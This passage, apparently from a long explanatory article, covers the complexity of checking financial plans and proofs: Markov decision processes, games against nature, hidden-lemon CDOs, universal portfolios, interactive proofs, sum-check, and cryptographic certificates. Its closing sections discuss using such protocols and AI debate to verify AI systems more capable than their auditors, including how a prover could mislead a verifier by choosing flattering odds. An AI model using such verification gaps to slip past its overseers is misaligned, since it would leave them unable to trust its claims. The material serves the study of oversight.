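Most of these instructions are often unnecessary. If only the date and the fund's current value matter, and the fund rounds its value to one of 1,000 levels, the plan fits in a table of 30,000 entries. The prover can add to each entry the best chance of success from that point. The verifier checks the last quarter directly, then compares each earlier entry with the two entries that a good or a bad quarter would lead to. With 100 investments to choose from each quarter, this takes about six million look-ups and proves that no other plan does better.

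Such a problem is a Markov decision process, in which the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and the action taken. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that finding the best plan is complete for P when the planner always sees the state. A computer can therefore find the best plan in time polynomial in the length of the table, but using many processors at once probably wouldn't make it much faster.

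A fixed plan, which ignores what happens, is even shorter, but its exact chance of success can be hard to compute. The calculation is easy if all quarters are alike. Suppose a good quarter raises the fund by 6 per cent, a bad one lowers it by 4 per cent, and both are equally likely. The fund avoids a loss if at least 13 of the 30 quarters are good, which has a probability of 81.9 per cent. But suppose the plan stakes a different amount each quarter, such as $1,317,204 in the first and $2,860,951 in the second, and succeeds if the winning stakes reach a target total. The verifier then has to count how many of the 2³⁰ combinations of wins and losses reach the target. A laptop can try all of these, but 120 quarters have about 10³⁶ combinations, which is too many to try.

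The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems of counting the certificates for an NP question. Counting the winning combinations of stakes is among the hardest problems in #P, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for arbitrary amounts.

There is also reason to doubt that the prover could shorten the work with a certificate. Suppose a short program determines from the history whether a plan has succeeded. The claim that the plan succeeds with 100 per cent probability then means that no history makes it fail, which is a coNP question. If every true claim about a minimum probability of success had a short certificate, this one would too, and NP would equal coNP.

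### Games against nature

In 1985 Christos Papadimitriou studied "games against nature", in which one player chooses moves and the other only tosses coins. The question is whether the choosing player can win with a probability of at least one half. For example, if the player sets x, a coin sets y, and the player wins when they differ, the player wins half the time and so meets the threshold. The same player would always lose to an opponent who copied x. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys the work that followed from Papadimitriou's games.

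Papadimitriou proved that these games capture exactly the problems in PSPACE, just as games between two strategic players do. They are in PSPACE for the same reason as quantified formulas, except that the program averages the results wherever a coin decides. For the other direction, take a quantified formula from the previous section and let coins replace the ∀-player. The formula is true exactly when the ∃-player has a strategy that wins however the coins land. Then add one toss at the start that ends the game in a loss if it comes up tails. The ∃-player's best overall chance of winning is one half if the formula is true and less than one half if it is false.

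This argument depends on tiny differences in probability. If one line of play in 10²⁰ loses, the player no longer passes, although no investor would care about such a risk. But Feigenbaum reports a much stronger theorem, which follows from work by Carsten Lund and colleagues and by Adi Shamir. For any ε below 1, a polynomial-time program can turn any PSPACE question into a game of this kind with n variables. If the answer is "yes", the best strategy wins with certainty, and if it is "no", the best strategy wins with a probability below

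2^(−n^ε).

With ε = 0.9 and 100 variables, that is less than one in 10¹⁸. So it is hard even to tell certain success from almost certain failure. Anne Condon and colleagues extended the result to more practical problems, such as finding the best route through a network whose links may fail during the journey.

These statements are about the worst case. *An Improved Exponential-Time Approximation Algorithm for Fully-Alternating Games Against Nature* (2020) stresses that PSPACE-completeness does not rule out algorithms faster than trying every possibility.

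### Hidden information and short plans

An investor who cannot tell whether a recession has begun has to infer it from the quarters so far. Two funds with the same value today may then need different plans because their histories support different conclusions, so the table by date and value is no longer enough. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning for these partially observed processes is PSPACE-complete when the end date is fixed. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that, without an end date, no program can decide in every case whether a good enough plan exists.

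The difficulty of a planning problem also depends on how the planner describes the world. If the economy is represented by 100 yes-or-no facts, a description of how each fact affects the others may fit on a few pages, while a table of all the states has 2¹⁰⁰ rows. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, classifies planning problems with such compact descriptions. Its results follow, along with those for listed states and for hidden information.

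| Description of the world | Plans allowed | Does a good enough plan exist? |
|---|---|---|
| States listed, fully visible | any | P-complete |
| States listed, partly hidden, fixed end date | any | PSPACE-complete |
| States partly hidden, no end date | any | undecidable |
| Compact | any | EXPTIME-complete |
| Compact | short, may loop | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact | short, no loops | NP^PP-complete |

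The last entry combines two classes. PP contains questions such as whether a given plan succeeds in at least half of all equally likely histories. NP^PP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates for a verifier who can get the answer to any PP question in one step. Here the certificate is the plan itself. A prover can write it down, but the verifier must still solve a counting problem to check it. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* finds the same class for plans that are fixed sequences of actions. Littman and colleagues observe that if evaluating a plan is complete for some class C, deciding whether a good plan exists is typically complete for NP^C.

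Limiting the length of plans makes the problem easier when the description is compact. But when the states are listed, requiring a fixed sequence of actions makes the problem harder, moving it from P-complete to NP-complete. The planner can no longer work backwards through the table, choosing an action for each state, because each action in the sequence must suit all the states the planner might be in at that point.

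Planning is harder still for a team whose members can't communicate, such as a trading firm whose desks each see only their own market. Deciding whether the team has a good enough joint plan for the period up to a fixed end date is NEXP-complete. NP is provably smaller than NEXP, so some true claims that such a plan exists have no certificate of polynomial length.

### One decision now and one later

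Many financial and industrial plans have only two decisions. A fund chooses how much cash to hold, learns how much its members withdraw, and then decides what to sell. Operations researchers call this a two-stage stochastic program. The fund picks x to maximise

c·x + E[Q(x, ξ)],

where c·x is the immediate benefit, ξ stands for the random events, Q is the best result the second decision can still achieve, and E denotes the average over all outcomes.

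Martin Dyer and Leen Stougie argued in 2006 that computing this average is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P, even if the random quantities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Hanasusanto, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015), in *A Comment on "Computational Complexity of Stochastic Programming Problems"*, found that the proof was wrong because it equated 1 minus the average with the volume of a certain region. For four random quantities with equal weights, 1 minus the average can be −1/120, which cannot be a volume because it is negative.

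To repair the proof, they let T be a weighted sum of the random quantities and used Q(β), the average amount by which T exceeds a threshold β, counting zero when it doesn't. Apart from interest, Q(β) is the average payoff of a call option with strike price β on a basket of assets. A slight rise in β lowers the payoff by the same amount whenever T is above the threshold, so the rate at which Q(β) falls is the probability that T exceeds β. Computing Q(β) precisely at two neighbouring thresholds would therefore give this probability, which earlier research had shown to be #P-hard to compute.

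The theorem therefore still holds, but its proof requires extreme precision. For ten quantities with weights of 1, the error in Q(β) must be below about 10⁻⁵⁹. Hanasusanto and colleagues point out that sampling can solve many two-stage problems to within 10 per cent or even 1 per cent. One condition is that, whatever happens after a permitted first decision, some second decision is still permitted. They studied other problems, where chance also alters the effect of the second decision and a bad first decision may leave the planner with no permitted move. For those problems, finding a nearly optimal decision is NP-hard even if the allowed error shrinks only like one over a polynomial.

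Dyer and Stougie proved that certain planning problems with many stages are PSPACE-hard. In these problems, earlier decisions change the odds at later stages, as a large fund's purchases might.

### Checking a plan by simulation

Verifiers who accept an approximate answer don't have to count histories. They can draw m histories at random with the correct odds, run the plan in each, and note how often it succeeds. By Hoeffding's inequality, a close relative of the bound that Lipton and Young used, the probability that this fraction is off by ε or more is at most

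2e^(−2mε²).

To estimate the true probability to within 0.01 with 99.9 per cent confidence, the verifier needs m = ln(2000)/0.0002, or about 38,000 histories. This number does not depend on the number of quarters, so a plan for 300 quarters needs no more histories than a plan for 30, though each history takes longer to simulate.

Simulation works for any plan given as a fast program, including one that reacts to events, and the verifier doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. This is compatible with the hardness of games against nature, because the best strategy in such a game may have no fast program for the prover to hand over. Simulation also doesn't prove that a plan is the best available.

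An error of 0.01 is large enough to miss a rare but disastrous loss. Suppose a plan gains $1 in 99,999 histories out of 100,000 and loses $1 million in the other. It loses about $9 on average, but a verifier who simulates 38,000 histories has a 68 per cent chance of seeing only gains. Hoeffding's inequality also covers average returns, but the number of histories needed then grows with the square of the range of possible results, which is about $1 million here.

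The bound assumes that the simulated odds are the real ones. The example in which the fund avoids a loss with a probability of 81.9 per cent assumed that good and bad quarters were equally likely. If the real probability of a good quarter is 45 per cent, the figure drops to 64.1 per cent. A prover who supplies both the plan and the model can choose the more flattering odds, and a million simulations would then estimate the wrong number more precisely. The verifier could estimate the odds from past quarters instead. But estimating them to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes about 384 quarters, or 96 years, of records, and works only if the odds stayed the same throughout. If the AI system has a better model than its auditor, as Wäldchen suspects it might, an auditor who relies on their own model may reject a good plan.

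The bound also does not cover what an opponent might do. If a plan fails in only one of the 2³⁰ histories, random trials will almost certainly miss that failure, but a competitor who knows the plan and can steer events will produce that history every time. And if the market reacts to the fund's orders, histories drawn from past prices will not include that reaction, because the fund had not placed those orders.

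### Hidden bad assets

A seller of financial products can exploit the gap between finding an answer and checking it, even when the buyer knows the correct odds. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) begins with an artificial example. A contract contains a 1,000-digit number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of its factors. Someone who made the number by multiplying two primes can estimate the contract's value, but a bank that cannot factor it cannot tell what to pay. Here the seller can easily prove the contract's value by showing the factors.

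Their main result concerns a more realistic product. A bank owns 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million or, with a probability of 10 per cent, nothing. It sells the right to the first $80 million they pay and keeps the rest. If the defaults are independent, the buyer has less than one chance in a thousand of losing anything. Such a contract is called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). CDOs are supposed to solve the "lemons problem", in which buyers who fear being sold the worst goods pay so little that owners of good ones withdraw from the market. The bank keeps the part that takes the first losses, so the buyer doesn't need to know exactly how many of the mortgages are bad. The economist Peter DeMarzo had proved that this works for a seller with a single CDO.

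Arora and colleagues use a simplified model in which a seller has many CDOs built from classes of assets. Assets in a lemon class always default, while the others default with a probability of one half. The seller knows which classes are lemons, but the buyer knows only roughly how many there may be. Suppose each CDO contains 400 assets from different classes and pays a fixed sum if no more than 230 default. Without lemons, the expected number of defaults is 200, and the CDO fails about once in a thousand times. With 60 lemons, the expected number is 230, and the CDO fails nearly half the time. Assigning assets at random would spread the lemons too thinly to do much harm, but a dishonest seller concentrates them in some of the CDOs. Having fewer lemons adds almost no value to the other CDOs, since they would have paid out anyway, so the portfolio as a whole is worth less.

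The buyer can see which classes went into which CDO. With unlimited computing power, the buyer could use this information to check whether the portfolio is fair, by trying every possible set of lemon classes and looking for one that is over-represented in a group of CDOs. Random assignment almost never produces such a concentration, so if the buyer finds none, the portfolio is fair. But if 100 of 1,000 classes may be lemons, there are more than 10¹³⁹ sets to try.

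In a network that links each CDO to the classes it contains, the trap is a part with unusually many links. Arora and colleagues assume that no fast algorithm can tell a random network from one with such a dense part planted in it. Under this assumption, buyers with realistic computers cannot detect the trap, and the hidden loss can be larger than the loss the lemons would have caused in a direct sale. A shorter version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* notes that the assumption is more specialised than P ≠ NP. Proving P ≠ NP would therefore not prove the assumption, and a new fast algorithm could refute it without disproving P ≠ NP.

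Anyone who knows of a trap can prove it exists by listing the CDOs and the over-represented classes. An honest seller has no comparable way to prove there is no trap. Arora and colleagues relate this to the conjecture that NP differs from coNP. A prover who designs a portfolio and knows more about the assets than the verifier does is in the same position as the seller.

Buyers can avoid the problem by controlling how the portfolio is put together, for example by insisting on a public lottery to assign the assets. Arora and colleagues describe derivatives that are tamperproof in their simple model, and Zuckerman (2010), in *Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, constructed families of derivatives whose value hardly depends on where the seller puts the lemons. It is hard to establish whether sellers have ever tampered with derivatives in this way. In some versions of the model, buyers cannot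 prove the tampering even after the defaults, and Arora and colleagues expect that historical data would be difficult to use as a test.

### Financial guarantees with short proofs

Some financial claims do have short proofs that cover every possible future. Suppose an investor owns a share, buys the right to sell it for $100 in a year, and sells somebody else the right to buy it for $100 on the same day. If the share then costs $70, the first right is worth $30 and the second nothing. If it costs $130, the investor owes $30 on the second right and the first is worthless. For any price S, the total is

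S + max(100 − S, 0) − max(S − 100, 0) = 100.

The proof has two cases and uses no probabilities. But it shows only that the investor will have $100, whatever the package cost. In a competitive market, that cost will leave the investor with roughly the return on a safe bond. The proof also assumes that the other parties pay what they owe. An investor who buys only the right to sell keeps the chance of a gain and is sure of at least $100, less the price of that right.

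Thomas Cover proved a more surprising guarantee in *Universal Portfolios* (1991). With two assets, an investor can keep a fixed fraction b of the money in the first by rebalancing each quarter. Cover's portfolio divides the starting money evenly among all values of b from 0 to 1, and each part follows its own strategy. After n quarters, for every possible sequence of prices, the portfolio is worth at least 1/(n + 1) times as much as the best of these strategies, even though nobody could have known in advance which one that would be.

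To prove this, write the final value of one dollar under strategy b as a product of n brackets. Each bracket contains b times the growth of the first asset plus 1 − b times the growth of the second. For 30 quarters, multiplying out the brackets gives 2³⁰ terms, one for each way of picking an asset in every quarter. A term that picks the first asset k times has the factor

bᵏ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

and otherwise contains only price changes. Let C be the number of ways to choose k quarters out of n. Then C times this factor is the probability of k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability b, so it is never more than 1. Averaged over all values of b, it is exactly 1/(n + 1), because every number of heads from 0 to n is then equally likely. Each term for the best strategy is therefore at most n + 1 times the matching term for Cover's portfolio, and the same must be true of the sums. One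 inequality deals with all 1.07 billion terms.

The guarantee is weak over periods that matter to most investors. After 30 quarters, it covers only 1/31 of the best fixed mix's final value. If that mix tripled its money, Cover's portfolio is guaranteed less than ten cents for each dollar invested. The guarantee becomes more useful with time. Over 1,200 months, the shortfall is at most about 0.6 per cent a month. But if every fixed mix lost money, Cover's portfolio lost money too, because its value is the average of theirs.

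The proof also ignores the trading costs of rebalancing every quarter. If other traders react to the portfolio, the inequality still holds for the resulting prices, provided the fund can trade at them. But it compares the fund with what the best mix would have earned at those prices, and holding that mix might have led to different prices.

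## Theory on what a checker gains from random questions

An NP certificate is a fixed written proof. The verifier checks it without using randomness, and no prover, however powerful, can get a false claim accepted. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have worked out what a verifier can check under looser conditions, and in some cases it can check far more.

### A conversation without coins

*Computational Complexity*, a later draft of Arora and Barak's textbook (2007), shows that a verifier cannot check more claims just by questioning the prover instead of reading a finished proof. If the verifier uses no randomness, the claim and the earlier answers determine every question, so the prover can write out the whole conversation in advance. The verifier then only has to check that each question is the one it would have asked and that the last answer leads it to accept. The transcript is therefore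 an ordinary certificate, and the claim is in NP.

Coin tosses don't help either if the verifier must never accept a false claim. Any accepted transcript, together with the coin tosses behind it, would again be a certificate. The gain comes from combining questions the prover can't predict with a small chance of error.

### Questions the prover cannot predict

Someone who claims to taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi can't prove it in writing. But if a friend fills cups at random, a taster who is only guessing has less than a one in 10¹⁵ chance of naming the drink correctly 50 times in a row.

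The same idea works for a mathematical claim. Suppose two networks each have six people, and each person has two friends. The friendships form a ring in the first network and two separate triangles in the second. The prover claims that no renaming of the people turns one network into the other. If the claim were false, a list matching the old names to the new ones would refute it. The obvious way to confirm it is to try all 720 renamings, but for 60 people there are about 8 × 10⁸¹. The difference is easy to see with six people, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method, or even short certificates, for all pairs of networks that differ.

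A verifier can still check the claim by secretly picking one of the two networks, renaming the people at random and asking the prover which network it was. A powerful prover can always tell if the networks differ in more than their names. Otherwise, the renamed network could have come from either one, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

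Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that a verifier never needs to hide its coin flips from the prover, although secrecy seems essential in this example. For the two networks, the prover instead shows that a certain collection is large. The collection contains every network that matches either of the two after a renaming. Apart from a correction for symmetries, it has twice as many members if no renaming makes the two networks match. The verifier announces a random condition that each member has the same small chance of meeting, and the prover has to produce a member that meets it. The prover succeeds noticeably more often when the collection is larger, and repeating the test makes the difference clear.

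The class IP contains all problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs, in which a polynomial-time verifier asks a prover random questions. The verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 2/3 if the prover follows the right strategy, and a false claim with probability at most 1/3 whatever the prover does. Repeating the conversation enough times makes both error probabilities arbitrarily small.

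Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, recall that theorists generally expected IP to be only slightly larger than NP and not to contain all of coNP. According to Mittmann (2006), in *IP = PSPACE*, Lund and colleagues had interactive proofs for coNP, and for every other class with a fixed number of alternating quantifiers, on 13 December 1989, and Adi Shamir extended their method to all of PSPACE on 26 December. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that the claims a verifier can check through an interactive proof are exactly those that a computer can decide with polynomial memory.

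IP cannot be larger than PSPACE because the conversation is a game against nature, in which the prover chooses messages and the verifier tosses coins. More surprisingly, IP also contains all of PSPACE.

### The sum-check protocol

The method behind the theorem checks a sum that has far too many terms to add up. A small example shows each step. All calculations are modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts, and 112 becomes 11. Let

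g(x, y) = x + 2xy.

The prover claims that the values of g at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 4. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the claim is true. The verifier could easily add them, but can also check the claim as follows.

1. The prover adds up over y only and sends the result as a formula in x. Since g(x, 0) is x and g(x, 1) is 3x, the formula is 4x.
2. The verifier checks that the values of 4x at 0 and 1 add up to 4. They do. The verifier then picks a random number for x, say 7, where 4x is 28. The prover now has to show that g(7, 0) and g(7, 1) add up to 28.
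3. The prover sends g(7, y), which is 7 + 14y.
4. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 7 and 21, add up to 28, and picks a random number for y, say 5. The formula gives 77.
5. The verifier puts x = 7 and y = 5 into the original formula, gets 7 + 70 = 77, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 5. It can't send the true formula, 4x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. It needs a false formula whose values add up to 5, such as 5x. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and 5x equals 4x only at x = 0. At x = 7 the false formula gives 35 instead of 28, so the prover has to defend another false total. The true formula, 7 + 14y, would fail again because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 28. The prover might instead send 7 + 21y, whose values add up to 35. At y = 5 this gives 112, which is 11 modulo 101, but the verifier's own calculation gives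 77, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The checker accepts a false total only if a random number falls where the false line meets the true one. The chance of this is at most 1/101 in each round, so the overall chance is at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent.

With n variables, the protocol takes n rounds. If each variable appears to at most the power d, the formulas in each round are polynomials of degree at most d, and two different ones agree at no more than d points. With a prime p in place of 101, a false total therefore passes with probability at most dn/p. For 100 variables, powers up to 10, and a prime just above 2¹⁰⁰, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the verifier reads only 100 short polynomials, and the chance of error is below one in 10²⁷.

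The claim concerns only the values at 0 and 1, but the verifier tests other values, such as 7 and 5, because sampling the 2¹⁰⁰ original terms would almost certainly miss a single false one. Two different low-degree polynomials differ at almost every point, so a test at a random point is very likely to expose a false polynomial. Babai, Fortnow and Lund compare this property to an error-correcting code in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*.

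### From sums to games

A logical formula becomes a polynomial if true counts as 1 and false as 0. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The polynomial for a formula then equals 1 for each assignment that makes the formula true and 0 for every other, so its sum over all assignments is the number that make the formula true. A prover can show that no assignment makes the formula true, a typical coNP claim, by showing that the sum is 0.

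The fixed investment plan with 120 unequal stakes was also hard to check because it required counting the successful combinations. A formula can express the condition that the winning stakes reach the target, using extra variables for the running totals. A prover able to count the combinations that meet this condition could then convince the verifier of their exact number in several thousand rounds.

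Games also need quantifiers. "There exists" becomes a sum over 0 and 1, which is positive if at least one of the two terms is. "For all" becomes a product, which is positive only if both factors are. The formula "x differs from y" becomes x + y − 2xy. In ∀x ∃y (x ≠ y), the sum over y is x + (1 − x) = 1 for every x, so the product over x is 1 × 1 = 1 and the claim is true. In ∃y ∀x (x ≠ y), the product over x is taken first and equals y(1 − y). This is 0 for both values of y, so the sum is 0 and the claim is false.

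The product y(1 − y) contains y², although the original formula had only y. Each "for all" can double the degree in this way. After 40 of them the degree could be about 10¹², and the prover's messages would be too long to read. Shamir avoided this with extra variables, and Alexander Shen later found a simpler method. It replaces y² with y, which changes nothing at the points that matter because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The prover and the verifier repeat this replacement many times, each time with an extra round of questions to confirm that the prover did it correctly.

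For a game whose formula has 99 variables, such as the version of generalised geography with 1,997 points, this adds roughly 5,000 rounds. At the end the verifier knows, with a negligible chance of error, which player can force a win, although there are 2⁹⁹ ways to set the variables. The verifier doesn't have to play the game. It picks random numbers instead of making an opponent's moves, and for almost every number it might pick, a prover who made a false claim is left with another false claim to defend.

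### Proofs for later readers

The prover has to be present for these conversations, which probably can't be shortened much. Lund and colleagues point out that if a fixed number of rounds were always enough, all the classes with a fixed number of alternating quantifiers would collapse into one of them, and few theorists believe that they do.

A verifier might prefer a proof that somebody can publish now and others can test years later with random numbers. The class MA contains the problems whose "yes" answers have such proofs. It lies inside Σ₂ᵖ, which most theorists believe is smaller than PSPACE, so probably not every winning position has such a proof.

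Short proofs for game strategies would exist if programs of polynomial size could solve every PSPACE problem. The prover would publish a program that plays the prover's part, and the verifier would question the program instead. Publishing a dishonest program would not help the prover, because no prover can get a false claim accepted except with a small probability. If the program only played the game, the verifier would have to test it against every sequence of replies. But the published program must also answer the arithmetical questions, and the ability to choose good moves is not enough for that.

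The same approach can check a program that someone already has. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed "program checkers", which test a program's answer to one question by asking it related questions. Such a checker exists for quantified Boolean formulas. If a program reports that a position is won, the checker queries it on other formulas and almost certainly detects a false answer. The check covers only that answer, so the next position needs its own check.

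### Two provers in separate rooms

With a single prover, the verifier can check only problems in PSPACE, which probably excludes chess on large boards. It can check more with two provers who cannot communicate during the questioning. Arora and Barak compare the provers to suspects being interrogated in separate rooms. The suspects may have agreed on a story beforehand, but neither knows what the other is being asked.

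The verifier asks the first prover a series of questions, then asks the second prover one of them, chosen at random. The second prover doesn't know what else the first was asked, so the two answers are sure to agree only if both provers follow a table they fixed in advance. A single prover could instead adapt each answer to the earlier questions. The table can be exponentially long, but the verifier tests it with a few random look-ups rather than reading all of it.

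Suppose the verifier asks the first prover 100 questions and at least one answer departs from the table. Repeating one of those questions at random has at least a 1 in 100 chance of catching this. If the verifier repeats the whole procedure 1,000 times, provers who cheat like this every time have about a 4 in 100,000 chance of escaping detection.

Babai and colleagues proved that two provers can convince a verifier of exactly the claims in NEXP. These include the claim that a trading firm whose desks can't communicate has a good enough joint plan up to a fixed end date. The theorem also gives the first proven gain over written proofs. NP is provably smaller than NEXP, so a verifier who puts random questions to two provers can establish some claims that have no short written proofs. With one prover the gain is unproven, because random questions would add nothing if NP equalled PSPACE.

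For EXPTIME claims, such as who wins from a position in large-board chess, the honest provers need only exponential time. Two copies of the same program could serve as the provers, since provers may agree on everything beforehand. But the verifier must make sure they exchange no messages once the questions begin.

### Short certificates that depend on cryptography

In all these protocols, no prover, however powerful, can get a false claim accepted except by luck. A verifier who gives up this guarantee can go back to checking a single written file.

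The construction starts from probabilistically checkable proofs. A prover can rewrite any NP certificate as such a proof, a somewhat longer string in which an error in the original shows up almost everywhere. The verifier can then test the string by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long it is. But Micali (2000) observes in *Computationally Sound Proofs* that this saves no time if the verifier has to receive the whole string first. And if the prover keeps the string and only answers questions about it, a dishonest prover can make up each answer to suit the question.

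Joe Kilian found a way for the prover to commit to one string without sending it. He used a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find two files with the same fingerprint. The prover fingerprints the pieces of the string, then pairs of those fingerprints, and so on until one is left, which it sends to the verifier. To reveal a symbol later, the prover sends it with the fingerprints that link it to the one the verifier already has. For a string of 2⁴⁰ bits, or about 137 gigabytes, this takes 40 fingerprints of 32 bytes each. To change a symbol after committing, the prover would have to find two files with the same fingerprint.

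Micali then removed the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. The prover computes the questions by applying a hash function to the final fingerprint, instead of waiting for the verifier to choose them at random. A dishonest prover can try one false string after another until the questions happen to miss the errors, but with enough questions this would take too many attempts to be feasible. The resulting proof is short, and anyone can check it at any time.

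Micali's proofs work for every computation, including those outside NP. The time to check one grows only as a fixed power of the logarithm of the computation's running time, which for 2⁶⁰ steps is a power of 60. This is consistent with the belief that NP is smaller than PSPACE, because NP requires that false claims have no certificates, while a false claim can have a Micali proof that is supposed to be practically impossible to find.

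Micali could prove that guarantee only for an ideal hash function with completely random outputs, and conjectured that a real one can take its place. If P equalled NP and the algorithms were practical, a prover could search for false proofs efficiently. The conjecture is also an assumption about what provers can compute, and here the prover may be an AI system with methods that no cryptographer knows.

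### What the prover has to compute

In the small example, the prover added two terms to obtain 4x. With 100 variables, the first message alone requires a sum over 2⁹⁹ combinations, or about 6 × 10²⁹. The theorem that IP equals PSPACE assumes a prover who can compute such sums. A program that plays Go far better than any human picks good moves without computing them, so it may correctly judge that a position is won and still be unable to prove it. Micali calls the general protocol extremely wasteful of the prover's resources. His own proofs take little more work than the original computation, but for a game with 10⁴⁰ lines of play, even the original computation can be too much.

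The prover's wasted work is avoidable for ordinary computations, which a powerful computer can finish and a weak one can't. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, describes a protocol for a client who sends a calculation to an untrusted server. Under earlier protocols, the prover (here, the server) needed more than polynomial time even for simple problems. The new protocol requires server work only polynomial in the size of the calculation, and is secure against a dishonest server with unlimited computing power, without any cryptographic assumption.

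The protocol treats the calculation as a network of gates arranged in layers, with the input at the bottom and the result at the top. A sum-check conversation reduces the claim about the top layer to a claim about a random point of a polynomial that encodes the layer below. Further conversations carry this down to the input, which the client can examine directly. For an input of length n and a network with S gates in d layers, the client's running time is

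n · poly(d, log S),

where "poly" stands for some fixed polynomial. The client's work thus depends heavily on the number of layers but hardly at all on the number of gates. Adding a million numbers one after another takes a million steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, takes only 20 layers. The protocol saves most for calculations that many processors can share in this way, provided the network has a regular enough structure that the client never needs to see a full description of it.

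Some financial planning fits these conditions. Suppose a fund's best decision depends on three quantities with 1,000 levels each, and a short rule gives the odds. The planning table then has a billion entries per quarter, but processors can fill in all of a quarter's entries at the same time. The number of layers therefore depends mainly on the number of quarters, so in principle the fund's auditor could check the result with far less work than filling in the table takes. The server still has to fill in the table, which no server could do if the decision depended on 100 separate yes-or-no facts about the economy instead of three quantities.

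*On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* mentions another case in which it is not a problem for the prover to need a lot of computation. Sometimes the prover already knows something the verifier doesn't, such as an NP certificate, and wants to prove the claim without revealing that information.

### Exact claims and unexplained answers

Every protocol so far starts from an exact claim. In the last step of the sum-check protocol, the verifier puts numbers such as 7 and 5 into the formula that defines the game, so someone must have written that formula. For a pension fund, it would have to cover the odds of every relevant event and the market's reaction to the fund's own trades. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes that people use such protocols to check the safety of AI systems much more capable than themselves, with an error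 probability as low as 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But someone must first identify the property to check and express it in a suitable mathematical form, and Carlson acknowledges that the field has no precise definition of safety. The low error probability applies only to the claim as written. These theorems also don't apply to a person's judgement of whether a plan is good, because a judge can assess an actual plan but not one where x = 7. Researchers have proposed debate between AI systems for such questions.

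The verifier also learns very little besides the verdict. A proof that the first player can win from a certain position doesn't reveal a winning move. The verifier can ask the prover to name one and prove that the first player can still win after it, and repeat this at every later turn. With this help the verifier would play perfectly without understanding the moves.

Cryptographers sometimes want a zero-knowledge proof, in which the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), notes from a lecture course at MIT, describes such a proof for the claim that the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ. The prover locks the colour of each point in a separate digital box. The verifier picks a link at random, the prover opens the boxes at its two ends, and the verifier checks that the colours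 differ. The prover then swaps the three colours around at random and locks everything again for the next round. If three colours are not enough, at least one link has the same colour at both ends. With 100 links, the verifier has at least a 1 per cent chance of picking such a link in each round, and is practically certain to pick one within 10,000 rounds. An honest prover's colouring stays secret. Lund and colleagues note that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, every PSPACE claim has a zero-knowledge proof.

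### Training a network as the prover

Wäldchen has proposed that a neural network could learn to prove its claims about games. He starts from the Bellman equation, which many game-playing programs already use. It relates the value of a position to the values of the positions one move later. If a value of 1 means that the player can still win and 0 means that they can't, a position where it is the player's turn has the same value as the best position they can move to.

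When a position can lead to two next positions with values a and b, Wäldchen replaces "the higher of a and b" with a + b − ab. The two expressions agree when a and b are 0 or 1, but the new one is a polynomial, so the verifier can also test it at random points. For a = 3 and b = 5, the result is −7, or 94 modulo 101. No position has this value, but a prover has to compute it correctly to pass. With this replacement, the checks in the interactive proof closely resemble the equation that programmers already train networks to satisfy.

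Wäldchen planned to begin with tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Hex. The network would learn to predict whether a player can still win, then to produce the coefficients of the polynomials in the proof, given the verifier's earlier random numbers. One difficulty he saw was that a standard network would have to learn to multiply polynomials. Units that square their input would make this easier, but in a network built only from such units, the degree grows exponentially with the number of layers. Tensor networks, a different kind of model, can represent huge polynomials of limited degree but differ greatly from the usual deep learning methods. He also left open how to include chance and how to make the method tolerate occasional mistakes.

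Mistakes matter much more in an interactive proof than in playing a game. A program that finds the right move 99 per cent of the time can be a very strong player, but a prover whose messages each independently have a 99 per cent chance of being correct completes a 100-round proof without error only 37 per cent of the time. Gozon and Tian add that the polynomials in the proof that IP equals PSPACE are highly unnatural for language models, which learn from ordinary text. The theorem guarantees that an honest prover exists but gives no method for training one.

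Wäldchen published the idea as a plan, without results, and he doesn't appear to have carried it out. ML Anthology lists four of his papers from 2021 to 2024 under *Wäldchen, Stephan* and a 2025 paper under *Waeldchen, Stephan*. One of the four trains networks to play Connect Four, but its purpose is to compare methods for explaining a network's decisions. The 2025 paper deals with the internal features of neural networks. Other researchers have trained provers and verifiers on simpler tasks, though *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) still found a gap between the theory and its practical use.

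## Theory on human judges and debating AI systems

The sum-check protocol ends with the verifier putting numbers into a formula, but there is no formula for whether a contract is fair. A person can read a specific clause and say yes or no, and a checking method has to work with such answers. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and their argument determines which question the person has to answer.

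### Judgement as a black box

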